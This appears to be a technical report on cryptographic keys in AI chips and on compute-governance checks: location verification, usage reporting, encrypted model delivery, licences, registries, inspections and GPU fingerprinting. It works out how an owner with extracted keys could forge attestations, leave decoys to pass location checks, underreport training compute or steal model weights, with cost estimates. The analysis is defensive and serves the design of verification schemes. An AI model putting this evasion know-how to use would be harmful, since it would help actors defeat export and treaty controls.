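Several compilers are safer than one only if they have to agree. Suppose there are five, each with an independent 5% chance of being corrupt. If the verifier accepts any machine that at least one of them lists, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If three of the five must approve every machine, the chance that a majority is corrupt is about 0.1%. These figures assume the compilers are independent, which is doubtful if all five are subject to the same government.

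### Tying the evidence to one machine

An attacker can combine genuine evidence from two computers without forging a signature. For example, a program can run on a machine in the attacker's basement while a cloud server supplies the proof of location. Rezabek and colleagues designed the Data Center Execution Assurance protocol to counter this. The cloud server has a trusted platform module with a key that the cloud company has certified, and the protected virtual machine includes a hash of that key in its attestation. The verifier sends a fresh nonce to the module and the virtual machine, checks both signatures, and compares the software measurements they recorded. If the virtual machine is in the basement, its attestation contains the hash of a different key.

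The protocol also checks the software that manages the virtual machines, which owner endorsement doesn't cover. But it needs more cooperation from the cloud company, and the researchers' prototype works only with Intel's TDX on Google's cloud. It relies on the processor's attestation being authentic. Someone with a stolen PCK could probably rent a genuine cloud server and copy the hash of its key into a forged attestation, along with matching measurements. To catch this, the verifier would also need a list of the cloud company's processors, which some of the same researchers had proposed earlier, according to Sakurai.

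*PRA-TLS* (2026) tests whether two programs are on the same processor by having each request a key that only its own processor can produce. One program encrypts the verifier's nonce with its key, and the other tries to decrypt it. If an attacker has passed the request to another machine, the keys differ and the decryption fails. This stops an attacker who can only relay messages between honest machines, but not one with a stolen PCK, who can run an altered program anywhere and attest that it is the approved one.

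The borrowed Nvidia attestation shows how hard it is to tie a GPU to its host. If the main processor's statement named the GPU, a forger with the processor's key could write in any name. If the GPU's statement named the main processor, the GPU would need a way to check that name, or it would sign whatever its host supplied. A register of which GPU is in which server avoids this difficulty. It would have shown the mismatch in Chuang and colleagues' forgery, which named the processor whose key they had stolen but used a GPU attestation from a different computer. However, someone has to update the register after every repair, and it doesn't help against an owner who extracts the processor's key from the same server that holds the listed GPU.

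### Expiry and duplicate identities

Short-lived certificates limit how long a thief can use a stolen key, but only if the thief can't renew them. Suppose a chip uses its factory secret to get a weekly certificate for a temporary key. A thief who copies only the temporary key loses access within a week, but one who copies the factory secret can request a new certificate every week, as the real chip does. Intel could replace a stolen PCK by raising the processor's security version, but the thief could extract the new one because the memory encryption would still have the same weakness. Renewal helps most if it requires something a thief can't do remotely, such as showing the machine to an inspector.

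Verifiers can also look for the same identity in two places. With unique keys, every forgery carries the identifier of the chip that the key came from. If the real chip attests in Frankfurt while a copy of its key signs in Singapore, a verifier that sees both statements knows that something is wrong. Suppose the real chip attests on 30% of days and the thief, who doesn't know when, uses its key on 10% of days. They coincide on 3% of days, and the chance of at least one coincidence in 90 days is

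1 − 0.97⁹⁰ ≈ 94%.

An owner who has extracted the key can switch off the real chip so that it is never active at the same time as a forgery. Verifiers can still add up the work attributed to the chip. In the example of the dishonest hosting company, chip number 7 can't be serving 500 customers full time. But each of the 500 services sees only its own dealings with the company, so they would have to pool their records to notice, and doing so would show each of them which machines the others use. If they did, the company would need more extracted keys to pretend to have more machines, and its cost would again rise with the number of keys.

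Duplicate detection works only with unique keys and signatures that reveal them, because honest chips that share a key look like duplicates too.

### Shared and unique keys under each check

A verifier can move from membership checks to registry checks by compiling a list, without changing the hardware. Replacing shared keys usually requires new chips. The table shows the damage one extracted key can do in a population of a million chips if verifiers don't pool their records.

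| | Membership check | Registry check |
|---|---|---|
| **One key shared by all the chips** | The forger deceives every verifier and can invent any number of machines. Revoking the key shuts out all million chips. | The forger can pose as any listed chip, because the signature doesn't show which chip made it. Revoking the key shuts out every chip on the list. |
| **A unique key in each chip** | The forger deceives every verifier, although only one chip has lost its key. Revoking the key shuts out one chip, but first somebody has to notice the theft. | The forger can pose only as the chip that lost its key, and only to verifiers that list it. Posing as another chip requires another extraction. Removing the chip from the list affects no other chip. |

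## What key design means for AI accelerators

Nvidia gives each of its data-centre GPUs a unique key, so extracting one key should expose only that chip. The harm depends on what verifiers use the chips' attestations for. Researchers have proposed using keys in AI chips to check where the chips are, report how much computing they do, deliver confidential models to them and enforce licences. One stolen device key is enough to steal a model, but a well-designed licence scheme does not rely on a secret key in the chip.

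### What Nvidia documents

Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists three GPU generations, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin, that support confidential computing with hardware-based attestation. The H100 and H200 belong to the Hopper generation. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how circuits on the die use a key in the GPU's fuses to establish its identity and run only firmware that Nvidia has signed, but it leaves out most of the details. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues worked out more of the H100's procedure from Nvidia's patents, its open-source driver code and their own measurements.

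Every H100 GPU has its own elliptic-curve key pair. The factory burns the private half, called the Device Identity Key, into the chip's fuses, and only SEC2, a small security processor on the GPU, can read it. When the GPU starts, it mixes its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, which signs the GPU's reports. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key. An attacker who copies the attestation key can sign reports with it. Copying the identity key lets an attacker certify any number of new attestation keys.

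The full chain has five certificates. The GPU supplies the attestation certificate and the device's identity certificate. The driver supplies the other three, which belong to the factory's signing authority, the GPU model and Nvidia's root. The verifier replaces the driver's copy of the root certificate with its own, so a malicious driver can't substitute a false one. It then checks the signatures and compares the report's measurements (up to 64) with reference values that Nvidia publishes.

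The verifier also checks whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes a service that provides this information in real time. If Nvidia has put a certificate on hold, the verifier's result includes a warning, according to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*. If Nvidia has revoked a certificate in a GPU's chain, Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device or software and replace it. Nvidia can therefore reject one GPU without affecting the rest.

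This makes every verifier dependent on Nvidia. Intel offers a verification service that can check GPU reports locally, but it still gets reference values and certificate status from Nvidia. A government that relied on this service would learn of a stolen key only if Nvidia knew about it and chose to revoke the certificate.

Nvidia's other parts have keys too. In the switch tray of a GB200 rack, the management controller, the switch chip and several other components each attest separately, according to Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View*. Nvidia planned to extend this to whole Vera Rubin racks, with dozens of GPUs, processors and switches attesting as one system, according to the programme of the CC Summit (2026), a confidential-computing conference. Someone impersonating a complete rack would then need many keys. The BlueField-3, a network processor, creates a new signing key each time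 it starts, and its certificates include hashes of the firmware, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. A verifier can therefore tell which firmware a signing key belongs to.

### What Nvidia leaves undisclosed

Nvidia aims to protect against basic physical attacks, such as devices that tap the connections between the GPU and the main processor, but Nertney and Mandakolathur list "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. The memory attack behind TEE.fail would be hard to repeat on an H100, because the GPU's memory is inside the same package as the chip. Gu and colleagues expect that opening the package to probe it would carry a high risk of destroying the silicon.

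Caliptra's published design shows how each chip gets its secret and how the factory certifies the public key. Nvidia's white paper explains neither for its GPUs. Nvidia could have had each H100 generate its own key, written the keys in from a server or derived them from a master key. Each GPU would have a unique key with any of the three methods, and its certificate would look the same. Nvidia says that each attesting component in the switch tray has the only copy of its key. That would rule out a copy at Nvidia, but the statement doesn't cover the GPUs or explain how the factory makes the keys.

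Outsiders also don't know how well the H100 protects its key while using it. Gu and colleagues couldn't establish which processor on the GPU produces the attestation. A talk at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference, named one processor, and the company's patents named another. The researchers found weaknesses in how the GPU exchanges data with its host, such as unencrypted details about commands, but none of these exposed the identity key.

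An attacker who owns the GPU can also choose its mode. In confidential mode, Nvidia disables a hardware debugging port and hides most of the control registers, which hold the GPU's settings, from software on the host. Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million register addresses in both modes. About 333,000 returned a value in ordinary mode, compared with 1,042 in confidential mode. Only SEC2 can read the key, even in ordinary mode, but the owner can study the chip in its more open mode and switch to confidential mode only to attest.

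Researchers have also designed confidential computing for other accelerators, including Graphcore's IPUs. Gu and colleagues note that the designers of such chips have had more freedom to change the hardware. Caliptra is more useful for comparing ways of making keys, though, because its specification describes each step.

### Location checks by response time

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from a think tank, gives the limit as

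D = 200 × T,

where *D* is the greatest possible distance in kilometres and *T* is the one-way travel time in milliseconds. The landmark measures the round trip and halves it. A reply that arrives after 6 milliseconds took at most 3 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 600 kilometres.

Seoul is about 600 kilometres from Qingdao in China, so a landmark in Seoul can rule out Qingdao only if the chip's reply takes less than 6 milliseconds. The time the chip takes to compute its signature counts against an honest owner, because each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the chip's maximum possible distance from the landmark. A cautious verifier would also allow for radio links, which carry signals at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and would require a reply within 4 milliseconds.

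A fast reply proves that the responder is near. Internet traffic often takes long detours, though, so a slow reply proves very little. IAPS found that messages between Seoul and Shanghai take about as long as messages between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times as far away. It expects a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum might wrongly reject more than half of the honest chips. Putting more landmarks near the chips would remedy this, and IAPS estimates that a basic system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

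Near a border, an owner can cheat a location check without extracting a key. Kaliningrad in Russia is about 100 kilometres from Gdansk in Poland, which adds only a millisecond to the round trip. If the landmark in Gdansk must allow for a few milliseconds of ordinary delay, a chip in Kaliningrad can pass the check over a private optical fibre. IAPS estimates that such a line rents for $7,800 to $117,000 a month, and one line could serve thousands of chips.

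To move chips much further, the owner needs the key. Without it, a computer left at the approved site would have to forward each challenge to the distant chip and wait for the answer, and the delay would reveal the distance. With a copied key, the computer can sign the answer itself. Signing takes very little computing power, so the computer doesn't need to be a GPU. The real chip can then train models abroad, as long as its owner never lets it answer a challenge there.

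An owner who copies a chip's device key can move that chip and leave a decoy at the approved site to answer the location checks with the copied key. The decoy must keep running for as long as the checks continue. If the whole fleet shares one key, copying it lets the owner move every chip.

### Reports of computing use

A regulator may want to know how much computing a company has used to train a model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a scheme in which a meter on each chip counts a quantity such as clock cycles, the chip signs the total with its own key, and the regulator adds up the signed totals. Someone who has extracted a chip's key can discard the true report and sign a false report that the chip was idle. A counter that the chip can only increase doesn't prevent this, because the forger doesn't need to alter the counter.

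The owner needs to hide only enough computing to get below the limit. Suppose companies must report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in a 2023 American executive order, since revoked. A company plans a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the run would take about 13,900 chips working at full speed for 100 days. To hide a sixth of it, the company would have to forge the reports of about 2,315 chips. At the cost formula's illustrative prices of $5 million for development and $20,000 per extraction, the forgery would cost about $51 million if each chip has its own key and $5.02 million if they all share a fleet key.

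Altering the meter may be easier than extracting the key, because the chip will then sign the wrong number itself. The H100 counts operations, data transfers and power use, but Nvidia designed these counters for debugging, and Ansari points out that firmware interfaces can reach them. Ansari considers them the weakest of three proposed kinds of meter against a determined attacker. The regulator can compare the chip's reports with other evidence, such as the building's electricity use. It could also rerun a sample of the declared work on a computer that both sides trust, which would expose reports of jobs that never ran.

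Per-device keys work less well for limiting cluster size. In one proposal, each chip exchanges data at high speed only with chips whose cryptographic identities it recognises, up to a set number. But a company could run two supposedly separate clusters and pass training results between them through a few compromised chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that this could be much cheaper than attacking every device. The number of keys the company needs would then depend on the number of connections between clusters rather than the number of chips.

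### Delivery of encrypted models

A company that lets customers run its model on their own hardware can encrypt the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, before sending them. A server checks the attestation of the customer's machine and then releases the decryption key. Nvidia supports this procedure for protected workloads.

A thief with one accepted identity can forge an attestation, receive the model's decryption key and decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer. Revoking the identity afterward doesn't help, because the thief already has a copy of the weights. At the illustrative prices, the attack costs $5.02 million whether the chips have a fleet key or device keys. A registry lets the company refuse strangers' machines, but a listed customer can still extract the key from its own machine.

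The thief may not need the GPU's key. Intel explains that trust in the GPU depends on the main processor's protected environment, so an attack on that processor, such as TEE.fail, may be enough. The thief might also tap the connections between GPUs. When a customer uses eight Hopper GPUs together, the data passing between them is unencrypted, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, but Blackwell GPUs encrypt it.

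A company could make theft somewhat harder by sending each GPU only its own share of the weights, encrypted to that GPU's public key. A thief who wanted a model spread over a rack of 72 GPUs would then have to extract 72 keys. At $20,000 per key, the theft would cost $6.44 million instead of $5.02 million, a modest increase for a model that may have cost far more to train. The scheme would require that the full set of weights never pass through the main processor.

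### Licences that the chip checks

A chip can also refuse to work at full speed without a valid licence. The licence contains the chip's identifier, a serial number and an amount of computing, and the issuer signs all three. The chip goes through four steps:

1. It checks the issuer's signature with a public key in memory that nobody can alter.
2. It compares the identifier in the licence with its own, so that the owner can't use one licence on several chips.
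3. It checks that the licence's serial number is higher than the last one it accepted, so that the owner can't use a licence twice.
4. It adds the amount to its allowance and counts down as it works. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops.

An attacker gains nothing by extracting the public key, because it can check a licence but not create one. The issuer keeps the key that signs licences. A leak of that key would affect the whole fleet, but the issuer can divide it among several parties. Ansari describes proposals that would require most of a group of governments to approve each licence.

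If a chip uses a symmetric key to check tags, anyone who extracts the key can also make valid tags. If all the chips shared one key, one extraction would let an attacker unlock every chip. Giving each chip its own symmetric key would limit the damage to that chip, but the issuer would have to keep all the keys or a master key. A public-key signature avoids both problems.

An attacker can still tamper with the chip by resetting the serial-number memory, interfering with the signature check or bypassing the meter. The attacker can publish only the method for use on other chips, so an owner has to repeat the work on each chip to evade its licence, even though there is no secret to extract.

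A licensing scheme that relies on attestation can have the same weakness. Suppose the issuer grants licences only to chips that pass a location check. An owner who has extracted a chip's key can leave behind a decoy that uses the key to pass the check, then collect the licence and send it to the real chip abroad. The chip will accept the licence because the signature, identifier and serial number are all genuine.

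| Use | What one extracted device key allows | What one extracted fleet key allows |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | One chip can move | Every chip can move |
| Usage report | The owner can hide one chip's work | The owner can hide every chip's work |
| Delivery of an encrypted model | A thief can copy the whole model | A thief can copy the whole model |
| Licence with a symmetric key | The owner can unlock one chip | Anyone can unlock every chip |
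| Licence with a public-key signature | The chip needs no secret key | The chip needs no secret key |

### Whether one extraction is tolerable

Defenders of device keys can argue that a verifier should be able to live with an occasional extraction:

1. Each chip's key is independent of all the others.
2. Verifiers check each chip against a registry.
3. Somebody notices when two machines use the same identity.
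4. Extracting each further key costs more than it is worth to the attacker.
5. Therefore, one extraction does little harm and attackers won't extract many keys.

The argument fails for encrypted models, because a single extraction is enough to cause all the harm. For location checks and usage reports, the argument holds if its premises are true.

Nobody outside Nvidia can confirm the first premise. The keys are unique, but that is also true of keys derived from a master key.

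The second premise is false at present. Nvidia's revocation service confirms that a certificate is genuine and still valid, but it doesn't record who should have the chip or where. Ansari rates registries as achievable in the near term. Chips already sold would be harder to register, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that there are millions of them and no known central record.

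The third premise is weak for location checks. Duplicate detection works only if both the real chip and the copy attest, and an owner who has moved a chip has no reason to let it attest. The verifier will see a single identity that answers every challenge on time from the expected location.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise, which is hardest to defend when the attacker is a state that owns many thousands of chips. Extracting 10,000 keys costs $205 million at the illustrative prices, and extracting 100,000 costs about $2 billion. A smuggler couldn't afford this, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that governments might spend billions of dollars to get around an agreement. If each repeat extraction cost $100, 100,000 keys would cost only $15 million.

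A state could also lower the repeat cost through practice. In factories, the cost of making a unit often falls by a fixed percentage each time total output doubles. If the cost of an extraction started at $20,000 and fell by 20% with each doubling, 10,000 extractions would cost about $15 million instead of $200 million. This rate is an assumption, and extraction may not improve in the same way. But a repeat cost measured on the first few chips could greatly overstate the cost per chip in a large programme.

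The strongest defence of the fourth premise is the risk that extracting a key destroys the chip. A thief who wants an encrypted model can accept losing a GPU to get its key. If each chip has a unique key listed in a registry, an owner who wants to move or conceal a GPU gains nothing from a destructive method, because the decoy would be answering for a chip that no longer works. With a batch key, the owner could destroy one chip to get the key, then move the others while decoys answer for them.

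If a method destroys only some chips, the owner can still succeed, but at a higher price. Let *q* be the share of attempts that destroy the chip and *P* the value of a chip. Each chip that the owner frees then costs on average

(c + q × P) / (1 − q).

If each extraction attempt costs $20,000, a chip is worth $30,000 and half of all attempts fail and ruin the chip, each success costs $70,000 on average. That is more than the chip is worth to an ordinary smuggler. A state that wanted 10,000 working chips abroad would need to start with 20,000 and pay about $700 million. It might accept that, but it would also have to explain why 10,000 chips had stopped working.

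One proposal puts the AI chip and a small security processor inside an enclosure that disables the chip when it detects tampering. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that this would take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips. Each side in an agreement would have to trust that the other had not built a secret way into the enclosure.

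Per-device keys are a reasonable defence against companies and smugglers, if a registry exists and extraction is at least somewhat expensive or destructive. Against a state, they turn one cheap attack into a large programme that takes money, staff and time. The verifier still needs a way to detect such a programme without relying on the keys.

### Inspecting a random sample

Inspectors can look for missing chips directly, and they don't need to visit all of them. If a share *p* of the chips is not where the registry says it is, and inspectors check *n* chips at random, the chance that they find at least one missing is

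1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of the chips are missing, checking 300 at random gives a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, of finding at least one missing chip. The size of the fleet hardly matters, so 300 inspections work about as well for a million chips as for 10,000. Reaching the same probability takes about 3,000 inspections if 0.1% are missing, but only 29 if 10% are.

Sampling makes device keys much more effective, because it limits how many chips an owner can safely move. Suppose an owner has 10,000 chips and will accept a 50% risk of discovery. If inspectors check 300 of them, the owner can move only about 23. Developing the extraction method still costs $5 million, and 23 extractions at $20,000 each bring the total to $5.46 million, or about $237,000 per chip. With a shared key, the attack would cost nearly as much, about $218,000 per chip, because inspections limit the attacker to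 the same small number of chips.

Inspectors can test whether a GPU is real by disconnecting the machine from the network and giving it a calculation that only a real GPU could finish in the time allowed. This is a better test than checking labels, since replicas with the right serial numbers have fooled inspectors before, or asking the device to sign a nonce, since a decoy with an extracted key would pass. Inspectors should also choose the chips themselves and give little notice, or the owner could borrow chips from elsewhere to replace missing ones.

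Even if inspectors find every chip in place, they may still want to know whether anyone has tampered with them. Ansari argues that hardware for international agreements should aim to make tampering evident instead of impossible, as nuclear inspectors do with seals and cameras. If 1% of the chips have broken seals, a random sample of 300 will probably include at least one of them.

Ansari rates inspections as deployable now, while secure hardware for reporting compute use still needs research. The obstacle is political, because a country has to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. If a company's chips are in a friendly country, the exporting government could make access for inspectors a condition of sale.

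### Recognising a GPU without a stored key

A verifier could also try to recognise each chip by its physical behaviour. Tee and Happel tested this in 2026 with a program that makes the processing units of a GPU race to read and increase a shared counter. Tiny manufacturing differences affect the order in which the units reach it, and that order serves as a fingerprint. The verifier sends a number, called a seed, that sets which parts of the GPU take part and how long they wait. A different seed gives a different fingerprint, so the owner can't answer a new seed with an old fingerprint.

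The experiment ran the program on 24 rented Nvidia H200 GPUs, ten times per GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. For each GPU and seed, eight runs formed the registered record, and the other two were compared with the records of all 24 GPUs. A single run matched the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match of two runs raised the accuracy to 100%.

These results show that the method can distinguish a small group of GPUs, but a test of 24 is too small to establish how it would perform on a whole fleet. The 95% confidence interval for the paired runs has a lower bound of 98.5%. At that rate, a check of 10,000 honest GPUs would wrongly flag 150. Telling a million GPUs apart is also harder than telling 24 apart, because more of them will have similar fingerprints. Tee and Happel have not yet established whether the fingerprints stay the same as a GPU ages, changes temperature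 or moves to another building.

Each run also takes about 2.9 seconds, which makes it hard to check location from response time. An owner who made the program run 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to move the GPU about 2,900 kilometres further away without delaying the reply. A location check needs a program that takes much less time, or one that nobody can speed up. The verifier could use the stored key for the timed reply and the fingerprint for a separate check, but a decoy with the extracted key could then answer the timed challenge while the distant GPU supplied the fingerprint.

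The verifier also has to collect the fingerprints before it sells the GPU. Eight runs for one seed take about 23 seconds. Monthly checks over five years would need 60 seeds and about 23 minutes per GPU, while daily checks would need nearly 12 hours. Tee and Happel suggest keeping several fingerprinting programs in reserve, so that an owner who defeats one can't be sure of defeating the next. But the manufacturer would also have to run all of them on each GPU before delivery.

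Fingerprints also bring back a secret that covers the whole fleet, the verifier's database of seeds and expected fingerprints. Anyone who stole this database could forge responses from every GPU in it, as with a database of symmetric keys, so the verifier would have to guard it as carefully as a master key. A fingerprint is therefore most useful as a second check on a device key, especially during an inspection, when the inspector can run the program on the GPU in person and the time it takes doesn't matter.

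### Requirements for the keys in an AI chip

These attacks suggest five requirements for a chip whose attestations governments may want to rely on.

1. No secret that several chips share should be enough to sign an attestation or certify a key. Otherwise an owner could sacrifice one chip and forge reports for the rest, and the cost per chip would fall as the fleet grew. A shared wrapping key is acceptable only as an extra layer.

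2. Each die should generate its own identity key, and the factory should receive only the public half. This matters most between rival countries, where each side may trust the mathematics but not the other's factory. The chip should also be able to create a second key for a post-quantum signature, because it may stay in use for years after elliptic curves stop being safe.

3. The manufacturer should enter each chip's public key, model and first buyer in a registry before the chip leaves the factory. An owner who had the chip before it was registered could already have extracted its key. Later sales and repairs should update the registry, or inspectors won't know where to look. The registry should belong to an organisation that all the verifiers accept, since Nvidia doesn't support other organisations' certificates on the security chips that sit beside many of its components.

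4. A verifier should be able to reject one chip without rejecting any other. Each certificate needs its own serial number, and verifiers need their own list of rejected chips in case the manufacturer is slow to act or refuses. An honest owner whose chip loses its key should have a way to get a new identity for it after an inspection, since a rule that makes the chip worthless gives owners a reason to hide the loss.

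5. Firmware encryption should be separate from identity. If every chip holds the key to the same encrypted firmware file, someone will probably extract it. When the chip accepts only signed firmware and derives its identity from an unrelated secret, the manufacturer loses only the secrecy of the firmware.
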